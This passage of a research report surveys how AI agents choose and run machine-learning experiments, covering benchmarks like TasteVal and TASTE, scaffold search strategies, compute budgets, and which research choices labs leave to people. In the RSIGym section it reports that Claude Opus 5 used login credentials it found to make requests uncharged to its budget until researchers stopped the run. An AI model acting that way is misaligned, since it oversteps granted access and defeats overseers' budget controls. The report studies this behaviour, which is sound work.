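| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

At its average multiplier, Opus 5.5 needs about 17 GPU-hours to match what the best expert achieves in 40. The other three models with multipliers above 1 might be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving it out for everyone hardly changed their results.

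If a model never matches even the expert's first submission, a direct comparison can't measure how far behind it is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then converted the results into multiples of the expert baseline.

An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Almost all of the difference is the expert's salary. Opus 5.5 also used 23 fewer GPU-hours, but these are worth only about $57 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. On a project that would take an expert 100,000 GPU-hours, the same proportional reduction would save about $140,000 of compute, but nobody has shown that it holds for projects of that size.

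### Why the multiplier grows faster than the scores

The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months from 2023 until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period, with no clear change of pace.

Both trends can hold because scores tend to rise quickly at first and then level off. In this table of invented numbers, the first two columns show how an expert's score rises, and the last column shows the multiplier for a model that ends at the same score.

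| Score | GPU-hours the expert needed | Multiplier of a model that ends at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 0.82 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.93 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 1 |

A weak model has to raise its final score by 63%, from 0.40 to 0.65, to double its multiplier, while a model close to the expert's level has to raise its score by only 8%, from 0.93 to 1.00.

The real results follow this pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold and the final score about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold. Part of the acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from the models reaching the flat part of the curve, where small gains in score save many hours, rather than from a sudden improvement in their judgment.

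The multiplier is the more useful measure for a laboratory that needs a particular result and wants to use less compute. If the laboratory will use its whole budget anyway and wants the best possible result, the final score matters more. Opus 5.5 leads the best expert by 14% on final score.

The three-month figure does not depend much on how it is calculated. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated it in many ways, for example with different reference models, and the typical estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. When they left out the two newest models, 82% of their resampled datasets still showed a change of pace, compared with at least 91% in the other variations.

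### Different habits

The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. This did not hurt its results much, partly because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with little noise in the scoring. In noisier work, a model with this habit would build on many results that were due to luck.

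Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually made a single change at a time. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and canceled 11% of them, which saved compute on ideas that were going badly. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24 and canceled fewer than 3%, typically only because of bugs. Bundling runs can be efficient if they form a planned design, such as a factorial, but it removes the chance to change course after the first result.

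Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved their chosen solution after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and used the rest of the compute budget to adjust its hyperparameters.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a component that wasn't in the literature. None of the submissions fell into the "invented" class, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

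The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Better attempts by models also tended to involve more combining and modifying. The lack of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish models from people on these tasks, where a good combination of known methods may do better within 40 GPU-hours than a new idea. These results don't show how either would do on a problem that known methods can't solve.

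### More thinking, fewer GPU-hours

Letting a model reason for longer can replace some compute. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that had to generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary maximum effort and cost 53% more. The interval for that gain (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

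With the extra tokens, the model searched the literature more widely, and it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results and listed conditions for stopping a run. A laboratory could ask any researcher to do the same. These habits substitute labor for compute, and the extra labor would cost relatively little if each experiment used hundreds of GPUs.

Separating the researcher from the coding agent might have hurt the models' performance, since the researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate copy of itself, a difference well within the noise. The combined agent did about three times as many training runs, and its total model usage cost roughly half as much.

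### Hiding the scoring rule

In most of the tests, the researcher can check every idea against a validation score that closely matches the final one. Researchers at AI companies often have to build their own measure of progress, which may be a poor one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that gave the models no validation data and didn't explain how the final score would be calculated.

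| Model | Multiplier with the scoring rule | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

The multiplier roughly halved for both models, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions, and they would probably have done worse on them too. So the 0.54 compares a model without a scoring rule to an expert who had one, and it understates how the model would do against an expert under the same conditions.

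Both models made their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in choosing what to measure, as it does when people pick benchmarks for small models.

### Predicting a result before running the experiment

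A researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict results, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. A model read an experiment's description and the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, then predicted the validation score. They divided each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt, and capped the result at 2.

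Predicting that the score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it would equal the best so far gave 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211, because scores vary between runs of the same experiment.

Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, so their error is about 0.41. If scores in an attempt had been changing by 0.020 from one experiment to the next, a typical prediction would miss by about 0.008. That is accurate enough to skip an experiment likely to fail badly, but not to choose between two similar ones.

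The models' prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. At that pace, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The compute multiplier grew much faster over the same period, so better prediction probably doesn't explain most of its growth. The models may have improved more at reacting to results than at predicting them. No experts took the prediction test, so it can't show whether models or experts predict better.

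### From one GPU to a laboratory

The most serious limitation of *TasteVal* is that its tasks are small and neat. Each fits on a single H100, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. In a laboratory, one experiment may occupy hundreds of chips for a week, and its result may be a poor guide to the model the laboratory eventually wants to train. A researcher there has to choose experiments with far fewer chances to correct a bad guess, and to judge whether a gain at small scale will hold at larger scale, but *TasteVal* does little to test either skill.

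Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's tasks. They acknowledge that they did the rating themselves and that their tasks lack some of the most important kinds of messiness in frontier research, such as unclear goals and the need to coordinate with others.

The benchmark also leaves out the choice of problem. Each attempt runs one experiment at a time, so the benchmark measures only serial compute. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing even faster, but they haven't measured it.

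Other limits put the models at a disadvantage. They spent about a thirtieth as much money as the experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the best instructions or tools for them. The experts had a disadvantage too, because the monitor rejected more than five of their proposals per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with about one every two attempts for Opus 5.5. The rejections used no GPU time, though, and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system.

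The result is strong evidence that the best models can match good researchers at short, well-defined optimization problems, but much weaker evidence about how they would do on a laboratory's largest experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, though their forecasts of AI progress assume that the trend also holds for frontier research.

### Choosing between proposals

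Models do much worse when they have to judge research proposals without running anything. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship program, tested whether models could pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers preferred. An earlier Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

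Two researchers working independently preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, slightly less often than reviewers of ALMA's telescope proposals. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only scores that a researcher was strongly confident in after discussion. For the final benchmark of 92 pairs, they also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time.

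The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. All the others scored within the range that guessing could explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. So models that are much better at other work haven't clearly improved at this task.

One of the models' mistakes was systematic. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. A score below 50% can therefore come from a consistent preference that differs from the experts', and better instructions might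 partly correct it.

In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the people could discuss and revise their judgments but the models could not, and that the people agreed more often than chance only after discussion and revision. The person who replied accepted both points but argued that varying a model's reasoning effort was a more principled way to give it extra thought. More effort helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort, but didn't reliably help the other models.

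*TASTE* is also small. Distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses at random takes about 190 independent pairs, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *TASTE* has fewer than half that many pairs, and they aren't all independent, because some proposals appear in up to ten of them. It can show that models fall well short of 77%, but it can't rank them reliably.

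### Opinions, citations and outcomes

Expert opinion is a reasonable standard for whether a problem is worth solving but a poor one for whether a method will work, so a model can disagree with experts about a method and still be right. Baig and colleagues analyzed the researchers' discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique would generalize. An experiment could settle many of those. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment can settle.

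In *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well human experts and language models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On the pairs about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained for the task and given a tool for finding related papers was right 64.4% of the time on those pairs and 77% on the full test. Models without this training, including o3, did no better than guessing.

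If experts can't tell which of two published ideas worked better, a model that imitates their opinions won't learn to either. The specially trained model learned from results instead. However, published papers rarely report ideas that failed completely, so the test leaves out many cases where a good prediction would save the most compute.

Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025), in *The ideation–execution gap*, found another sign that judgments of untested ideas are unreliable. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or a language model, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after this work. Scores fell significantly more for the AI-generated ideas, which eliminated their initial lead over the experts' ideas.

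Citations are a third standard. *TastyBench* compares models' rankings of finished papers with how quickly the papers gathered citations. The paper also appeared under the title *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. Good experiments attract citations, but so do popular problems, well-known authors and useful code. Citation counts also don't show how much compute the research used, or how many failed runs came before the one in the paper.

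Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) report in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* that language models trained on journals' publication decisions learned a kind of judgment that neither leading models nor human experts had. Such a model could help an author choose a journal, but it will also learn editors' mistakes.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as success | Can it learn from results along the way? |
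|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Designs a series of experiments | A high score on hidden data | Yes, after every experiment |
| *TASTE* | Chooses between two proposals | Agreement with experts | No |
| Wen and colleagues' test | Chooses between two ideas | The idea that scored better | No |
| *TastyBench* | Ranks finished papers | Agreement with citations | No |

The last column explains much of why models can beat experts on *TasteVal* but barely beat guessing on *TASTE*. A model that can't predict which experiments will work can still run 24 of them and keep the best, which will be nearly two standard deviations better than an average experiment. If each experiment needs a month on a thousand GPUs, the model can't do this and has to choose a good one before seeing any results.

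A laboratory can test its own judges, both models and researchers, by asking them to predict the winner of each comparison before it runs. This takes a few minutes and no GPU time. At six comparisons a week, the optimizer team would need more than seven months to collect 190 predictions from each judge, so it makes sense for several teams to pool theirs. They should also record the expected size of the gain, because a judge who is right about nine small differences but wrong about the one large one isn't much use.

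## Getting AI agents to spend a compute budget well

A model with good judgment can still waste compute if the software around it is badly designed. This software, called a scaffold, runs the code the model writes, stores the results, and controls what the model sees before its next decision. A laboratory can change a scaffold much faster than it can train a better model.

### How a research agent searches

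Most research agents repeat the same loop:

1. Pick an earlier solution to build on. A solution is a complete program that trains a model and produces a score.
2. Ask the language model for a change to it.
3. Run the changed program and fix any crashes.
4. Score the result on validation data, and save the score with the code.

The saved solutions form a tree, with each linked to the one it came from. Search strategies differ mainly in how they pick the solution to build on. Greedy search always builds on the best solution so far and throws away any change that doesn't improve it. Tree search keeps several branches open, so it can return to a solution that scored slightly worse but may have more room to improve. Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions and makes new ones by changing its better members.

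*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as making a model fairer or getting it to forget part of its training data. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so that only their strategies differed. Every search ran three times, each time for 100 steps of up to 40 minutes on one GPU. The paper measured improvement over the starting code as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores.

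| Agent | Strategy | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy search | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that alternates between improving the best solution and repairing failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | A batch of ideas, each developed separately | 0.132 |
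| AIRA | Tree search with a formula for balancing promising and little-explored branches | 0.132 |

The simplest strategy did as well as the most elaborate one. The ranking of the others is less certain, because AIDE's lead over OpenEvolve comes entirely from one privacy task, where AIDE scored 0.530 and OpenEvolve 0.032. Without that task, they tie at about 0.16.

Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes help, and gets stuck when few do. They built a seventh agent that starts with greedy search and opens several branches once progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, the highest of the seven. But they tested it on the same 18 tasks that had given them the idea, so some of its small lead may be luck.

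Agents that found their first improvement early tended to finish with better scores, while how many tokens they used made no difference. However, The AI Scientist v2 took the longest to find its first improvement and still ranked first, so stopping every slow search would be a mistake.

### Fifteen candidates and one full run

An agent can write many changes and run only the most promising. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Oxford, added this step to a scaffold that always builds on its best solution.

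The agent writes 15 candidate changes to that solution. A language model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes 14 comparisons. For each comparison, it reads both plans, both programs, and earlier solutions with their scores. Only the winner gets a full run. Foster and colleagues ask the model to choose between candidates because they found it unreliable at predicting each candidate's score.

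In a second version, an agent gets five minutes on the GPU to run pilots, proxy experiments that test simplified versions of the candidates. The model receives the pilot results before it chooses.

Both versions ran ten searches on each of 20 tasks, and each search had 24 hours on one H200 chip. A score of 1 matches the best published result, and 0 matches the worst result from any agent.

| How the scaffold chooses among 15 candidates | Average score |
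|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning about them | 0.711 |
| By reasoning after five-minute pilots | 0.729 |
| By running all 15, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 |

The last row is a ceiling that no real agent could reach in 24 hours, because it leaves out the compute used by the 14 losers. Reasoning alone closed 42% of the gap between random choice and that ceiling, and pilots closed 70%. Both versions reached the random version's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. The pilots took some of the 24 hours, so the agent that ran them was slower at first and overtook the reasoning-only agent later. An agent with only a few hours may do better without pilots.

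The improvement is modest for any single search. A randomly chosen search with either version beat one without it about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals extend almost to 50%. Foster and colleagues also tested only one scaffold and one open model, Qwen3.6-27B.

In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of solutions from old searches, leading models acting as judges picked the better solution 65% to 67% of the time when they only read the code and earlier results. Accuracy rose to 79% with five-minute pilots and 83% with 30-minute pilots, but four-hour pilots added only one more point. Even without pilots, the judges did better than the models that compared safety proposals in *TASTE*, probably because they had the results of similar attempts. Giving them more earlier results made them more accurate. The test also left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which made it easier.

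Pilots trained on a sample of the data made less reliable predictions than pilots trained on all of it. Removing the learning-rate schedule and simplifying data augmentation (random changes to training examples that get more out of a small dataset) hurt predictions the most, because many candidates depended on these features. Training for less time did not hurt predictions. A pilot should therefore shorten training but keep whatever makes the candidates different.

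Suppose the optimizer team gives each of 15 candidates a pilot that takes 2% of a full run, then runs the pilot winner in full. This uses about 176 GPU-hours. If pilot scores correlate at 0.5 with full results, the winner will on average be 0.87 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. That is about as good as the best of three candidates chosen at random and run in full, which would take 405 GPU-hours.

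### Charging for thinking as well as running

Choosing experiments carefully also uses compute. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts planning and execution against a single budget of 1.5 million tokens. A planner model writes research plans, and a coding agent carries them out. The scaffold keeps all the plans in a tree. When it selects an untested plan, the coding agent runs it, and when it selects a tested one, the planner writes up to three variations.

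At each fork in the tree, the scaffold picks a tested branch v at random, with a probability that depends on the branch's average score Q and on how much of the budget is left:

$$P(v) \propto Q(v)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{\text{total budget}}{\text{remaining budget}},\ 10\right)$$

Suppose one branch averages 0.8 and another 0.4. The scaffold picks the better branch 67% of the time with the whole budget left, 80% with half left, and 94% with a quarter left. Trying the weaker branch makes more sense early on, when the agent can still use what it learns.

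The evidence that PrimeScientist needs fewer attempts than Autoresearch is stronger than the evidence that it gets better results. On 12 tasks of rediscovering published AI findings, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 with 13 attempts per task, and Autoresearch scored 0.702 with 27. But each system ran only one search per task, and one task accounts for two-thirds of PrimeScientist's lead. On six code-optimization problems, with three searches per problem, both scored 0.436, and PrimeScientist needed 22 attempts while Autoresearch needed 28.

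Evidence for the selection rule itself is weaker. It scored 0.537 on six tasks, compared with 0.502, 0.452 and 0.507 when α was fixed at 0, 3 and 10. Oddly, the middle value did worse than both extremes, and with only two searches behind each of those averages, the differences may be mostly noise.

PrimeScientist's budget also leaves out GPU time, which is what a team short of compute most needs to save. An agent could launch one enormous training run and still stay within its token budget. Yu and colleagues point out that the same method would work with a budget in dollars.

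*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets the budget in dollars. Its agents work on a machine without a GPU and buy everything else from five services, which train models, run them, provide answers from stronger models, evaluate results, and rent out separate computers for other work. Each service checks the agent's balance before starting a job and reports the cost afterward. *RSIGym* bills the agent's own thinking separately, so the budget leaves it out, which is the opposite of the gap in PrimeScientist's budget.

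Six agents tried to improve a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on five benchmarks, with $500 for each. They could change the model's training data, training settings and scaffold. An agent's score is the average share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed.

| Agent | Score | Spent, out of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.48 | $1,910 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.45 | $2,084 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | $1,096 |
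| GPT-6 Astra | 0.41 | $1,343 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.33 | $862 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.21 | $162 |

Meng and colleagues' conclusion that spending doesn't explain the ranking holds for the top four agents, but the two that spent least also came last. GPT-6 Sol stopped with 94% of its money left, and on two benchmarks it submitted a system without completing an evaluation.

A bigger budget didn't reliably help. When two agents got $1,000 instead of $500 on two benchmarks, three of the four results improved, two of them only slightly. In the fourth, Opus 5 spent about twice as much and did worse. Each result comes from a single run, so each change is weak evidence on its own.

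In one run, Opus 5 got around its budget by using login credentials it had found for its own model. It checked that requests made with them left its balance unchanged, and made 15 of them before the researchers stopped the run. The requests were worth only about six cents, but a budget can't limit an agent that can use compute without being charged for it.

### Good ideas dropped after weak tests

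In the benchmarks above, an agent can see whether its score went up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without such a score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas of language models and the other on detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own inference, and a separate GPU budget. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

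The agents proposed reasonable ideas, similar to the researchers' own early ones, and did all the engineering without help. But they gave up on the ideas after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. Because they started with their most ambitious ideas, they were left with the least interesting ones.

Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small test has a 30% chance of detecting the effect if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the test finds no effect, the idea still has a 24% chance of being right, so the agent has learned little. If the test could detect a real effect 80% of the time, the same result would lower the chance to 8%, and dropping the idea would make much more sense.

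The agents could have afforded better tests. Both could check their spending at any time, yet neither spent half of its $3,000 budget. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring the agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, but a second AI could lift the ban, and the agents still committed early.

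When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made the opposite mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left when it began scaling up the most promising one.

This evidence comes from only two research questions, and the graders knew that AI wrote the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders already doubted that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. But the graders' criticisms were specific, and AI reviewers raised many of the same ones while the agents were still working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

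### Crashed jobs and repeated ideas

Earlier agents had more basic problems. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the code behind five conference papers, with each paper's new method removed, and asked them to beat the existing methods. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs. Its progress usually stopped after about nine hours. Giving it another 12 hours and $10 for inference didn't help, and neither did a hint describing the paper's method.

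Several of the failures wasted machine time in ways that a scaffold could catch:

| What went wrong | Example | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waited for a dead job | A log file stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent looked at it six times that evening and decided that the output was delayed. | Raise an alarm when a log stops growing |
| The agent lost track of parallel jobs | It started three jobs, saw empty logs, and canceled all three after 52 minutes. | Run one job for a few minutes before starting more |
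| The agent built on an untested foundation | It kept predicting better results from a method that finished about 50 times below the baseline. | Reproduce the baseline before trying to beat it |
| Separate runs repeated one idea | More than 20 runs on one task all proposed the same combination of two known techniques. | Show the agent what earlier runs tried |

Giving the GPT-5 agent a tool for running experiments in parallel lowered the share of assigned subtasks it completed from about 27% to 11%. Each version with the tool ran only once per task, but the logs show that the agent spent its time on coordination problems.

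### Paying for small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR found that early records came mostly from applying known techniques, while later ones depended more on new ideas. This makes the contest a useful test of whether an agent can improve something that experts have long worked on.

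METR measures this ability with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more than the researchers. METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then ran six models, starting from a record set in March 2026 and spending up to $10,000 on each.

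GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Both reported faster times, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a speedup of about 1.5%.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of how much people must spend to get a 1% improvement. If it is $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The models' ranking hardly changes, so the measure is better for comparing agents than for deciding how much to spend on one.

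Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost. METR attributes this to its own scaffold, which gave every agent 32 GPUs at all times, leaving little reason to think before running an experiment. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to a few settings. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. The contest's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because they were closely tuned to the exact target loss.

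Agents can also make progress by running a huge number of experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. This 2% improvement took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, which is nearly three weeks of the optimizer team's budget. The chips would otherwise have been idle, so Prime Intellect gave up little by using them, but a team with a queue of experiments would have had to give up some of those.

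Newer models keep improving their results for longer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models that started from 3,290 training steps, when the human record was 2,600. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of that gap in the first day and 82% in just under nine days, though a typical run probably did worse. Still, a week of compute that GPT-5 would have wasted in *ResearchGym* can be worth giving to a current model.

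### Settings for the team's own agent

Suppose the optimizer team gives an agent 1,000 GPU-hours. Running pilots before full runs is the only one of these five settings that has been tested on its own.

| Setting | How the team could apply it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A visible budget | Show the GPU-hours, dollars and days left before every decision | Agents in *RSIGym* and the two case studies had one and still left much of it unspent. Neither study compared them with agents that had none. |
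| Pilots before full runs | Write 15 candidates, give each a pilot of two or three GPU-hours, and run one in full | Foster and colleagues tested this. The score rose from 0.711 to 0.729. |
| Required repeats | Accept a new best recipe only if it also wins on new seeds | METR told its agents to confirm promising results with eight runs, but didn't test agents without this rule. |
| Written predictions | Before each run, record the expected score and the result that would end the idea | In *TasteVal*, models did this more often when they had to think for longer. Nobody separated its effect from that of the extra thinking. |
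| A reserve for unlikely ideas | Keep 100 GPU-hours for ideas that don't build on the current best recipe | No study here set compute aside this way. The required exploration period in the case studies didn't work. |

The scaffold should enforce these rules itself. The agents in the case studies acknowledged their instructions about exploration early on but later ignored them, and both went over a page limit. The scaffold can block a new best score from being recorded without a second seed, even if the agent forgets the rule. It can also keep a search from ending while most of the budget is left, though that helps only if the agent has something worthwhile to run. If progress has stalled, the scaffold could release the reserve and require a candidate from a different branch.

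The team will have to test most of these settings itself, and full tests use a lot of compute. Each version that Foster and colleagues compared took 4,800 GPU-hours, almost as much as the team has for a week. To limit the number of full tests, they first tried their judges on pairs of old solutions with known scores. The team can do the same with its agent's logs if it saves the code and score of every run, including the failures.

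## Deciding which choices to leave to people

A scaffold can force an agent to repeat a result or keep searching, but someone has to decide which choices to leave to the agent. The optimizer team's choices range from whether to work on optimizers at all to what learning rate to use in a single run.

### Who decides what at the end of 2026

| Choice | Example | Who makes it in leading laboratories |
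|---|---|---|
| Which problem | Optimizers or training data? | People |
| Which approach | Test the new optimizer or improve the old one? | People, with proposals from AI |
| Which experiment | 30 runs or 14? | People and agents together |
| Which settings | Which five learning rates? | Increasingly agents |
| When to scale up | Does the optimizer go into the final training run? | People |

In September, OpenAI wrote that its people still choose what research comes first and which ideas are worth following up, and that they make the final decision on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. That covers the first, second and last rows, while the other two are inferred from what the agents do. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that monitoring training runs and giving technical help had grown a lot since January, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction.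 This may understate the agents' influence, because a recommendation that determines a month's work may take only fifty tokens to write, compared with thousands for a program.

Agents also need help with work that people have already defined. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention. According to OpenAI's figures from November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

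In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). We can't infer from this percentage which choices Claude makes, since it could come entirely from the lower levels. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering from research and provides a more direct test. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

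AI already has some influence on the highest-level choices in universities. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. So a person can make the final choice from a list an AI system wrote.

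### The case for people

People may keep making the higher-level choices because the goals of those choices are unclear. For example, whether a better optimizer matters more than better data depends on what the laboratory wants to release next year, and no validation score measures that. Hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the models' compute multipliers in *TasteVal*.

Supporters of AI can answer that the models built their own tests when they had no score, and that nobody has shown people to be good at these choices either. In *TASTE*, two safety researchers working independently preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. But some of their disagreements were about how to weigh importance against feasibility. A laboratory's leaders would have to decide that even if an AI system predicted results perfectly, because the answer depends on what the leaders want.

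Choosing research problems is also hard to learn because there are few outcomes to learn from. An agent can learn from dozens of small training runs in a week, but a team chooses a new problem only a few times a year and may wait another year to find out whether the choice was good. People have this difficulty too, since even a long career contains few such choices. A model can at least learn from everyone's published choices, although the published record leaves out most failures.

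The third argument is that people know what their laboratory needs, such as which team will maintain a new component and which promises the company has made to customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on the organization's own work tasks. None met its standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. Missing context may explain part of the shortfall, and companies can give models more context. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that already take part in the company's chats and schedule meetings.

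### The case for AI

The main argument that AI will take over this skill is that models are improving fast. The best models' compute multiplier in *TasteVal* has doubled every three months since December 2025, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The *TasteVal* gains, though, come from tasks with clear scores. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) likewise see strong returns from AI tools that help with design and subtler returns from tools that generate questions.

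AI judgment is also cheaper than a researcher's, but the savings matter less for bigger decisions. At $100 an hour, a researcher who spends a day on a decision costs $800. If the decision commits the laboratory to a $27,000 run, even a small improvement in judgment is worth more than the salary saved. Agents can also be expensive: Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up coding-agent bills of $23,000 a day, which would pay for 11,500 GPU-hours at $2 an hour.

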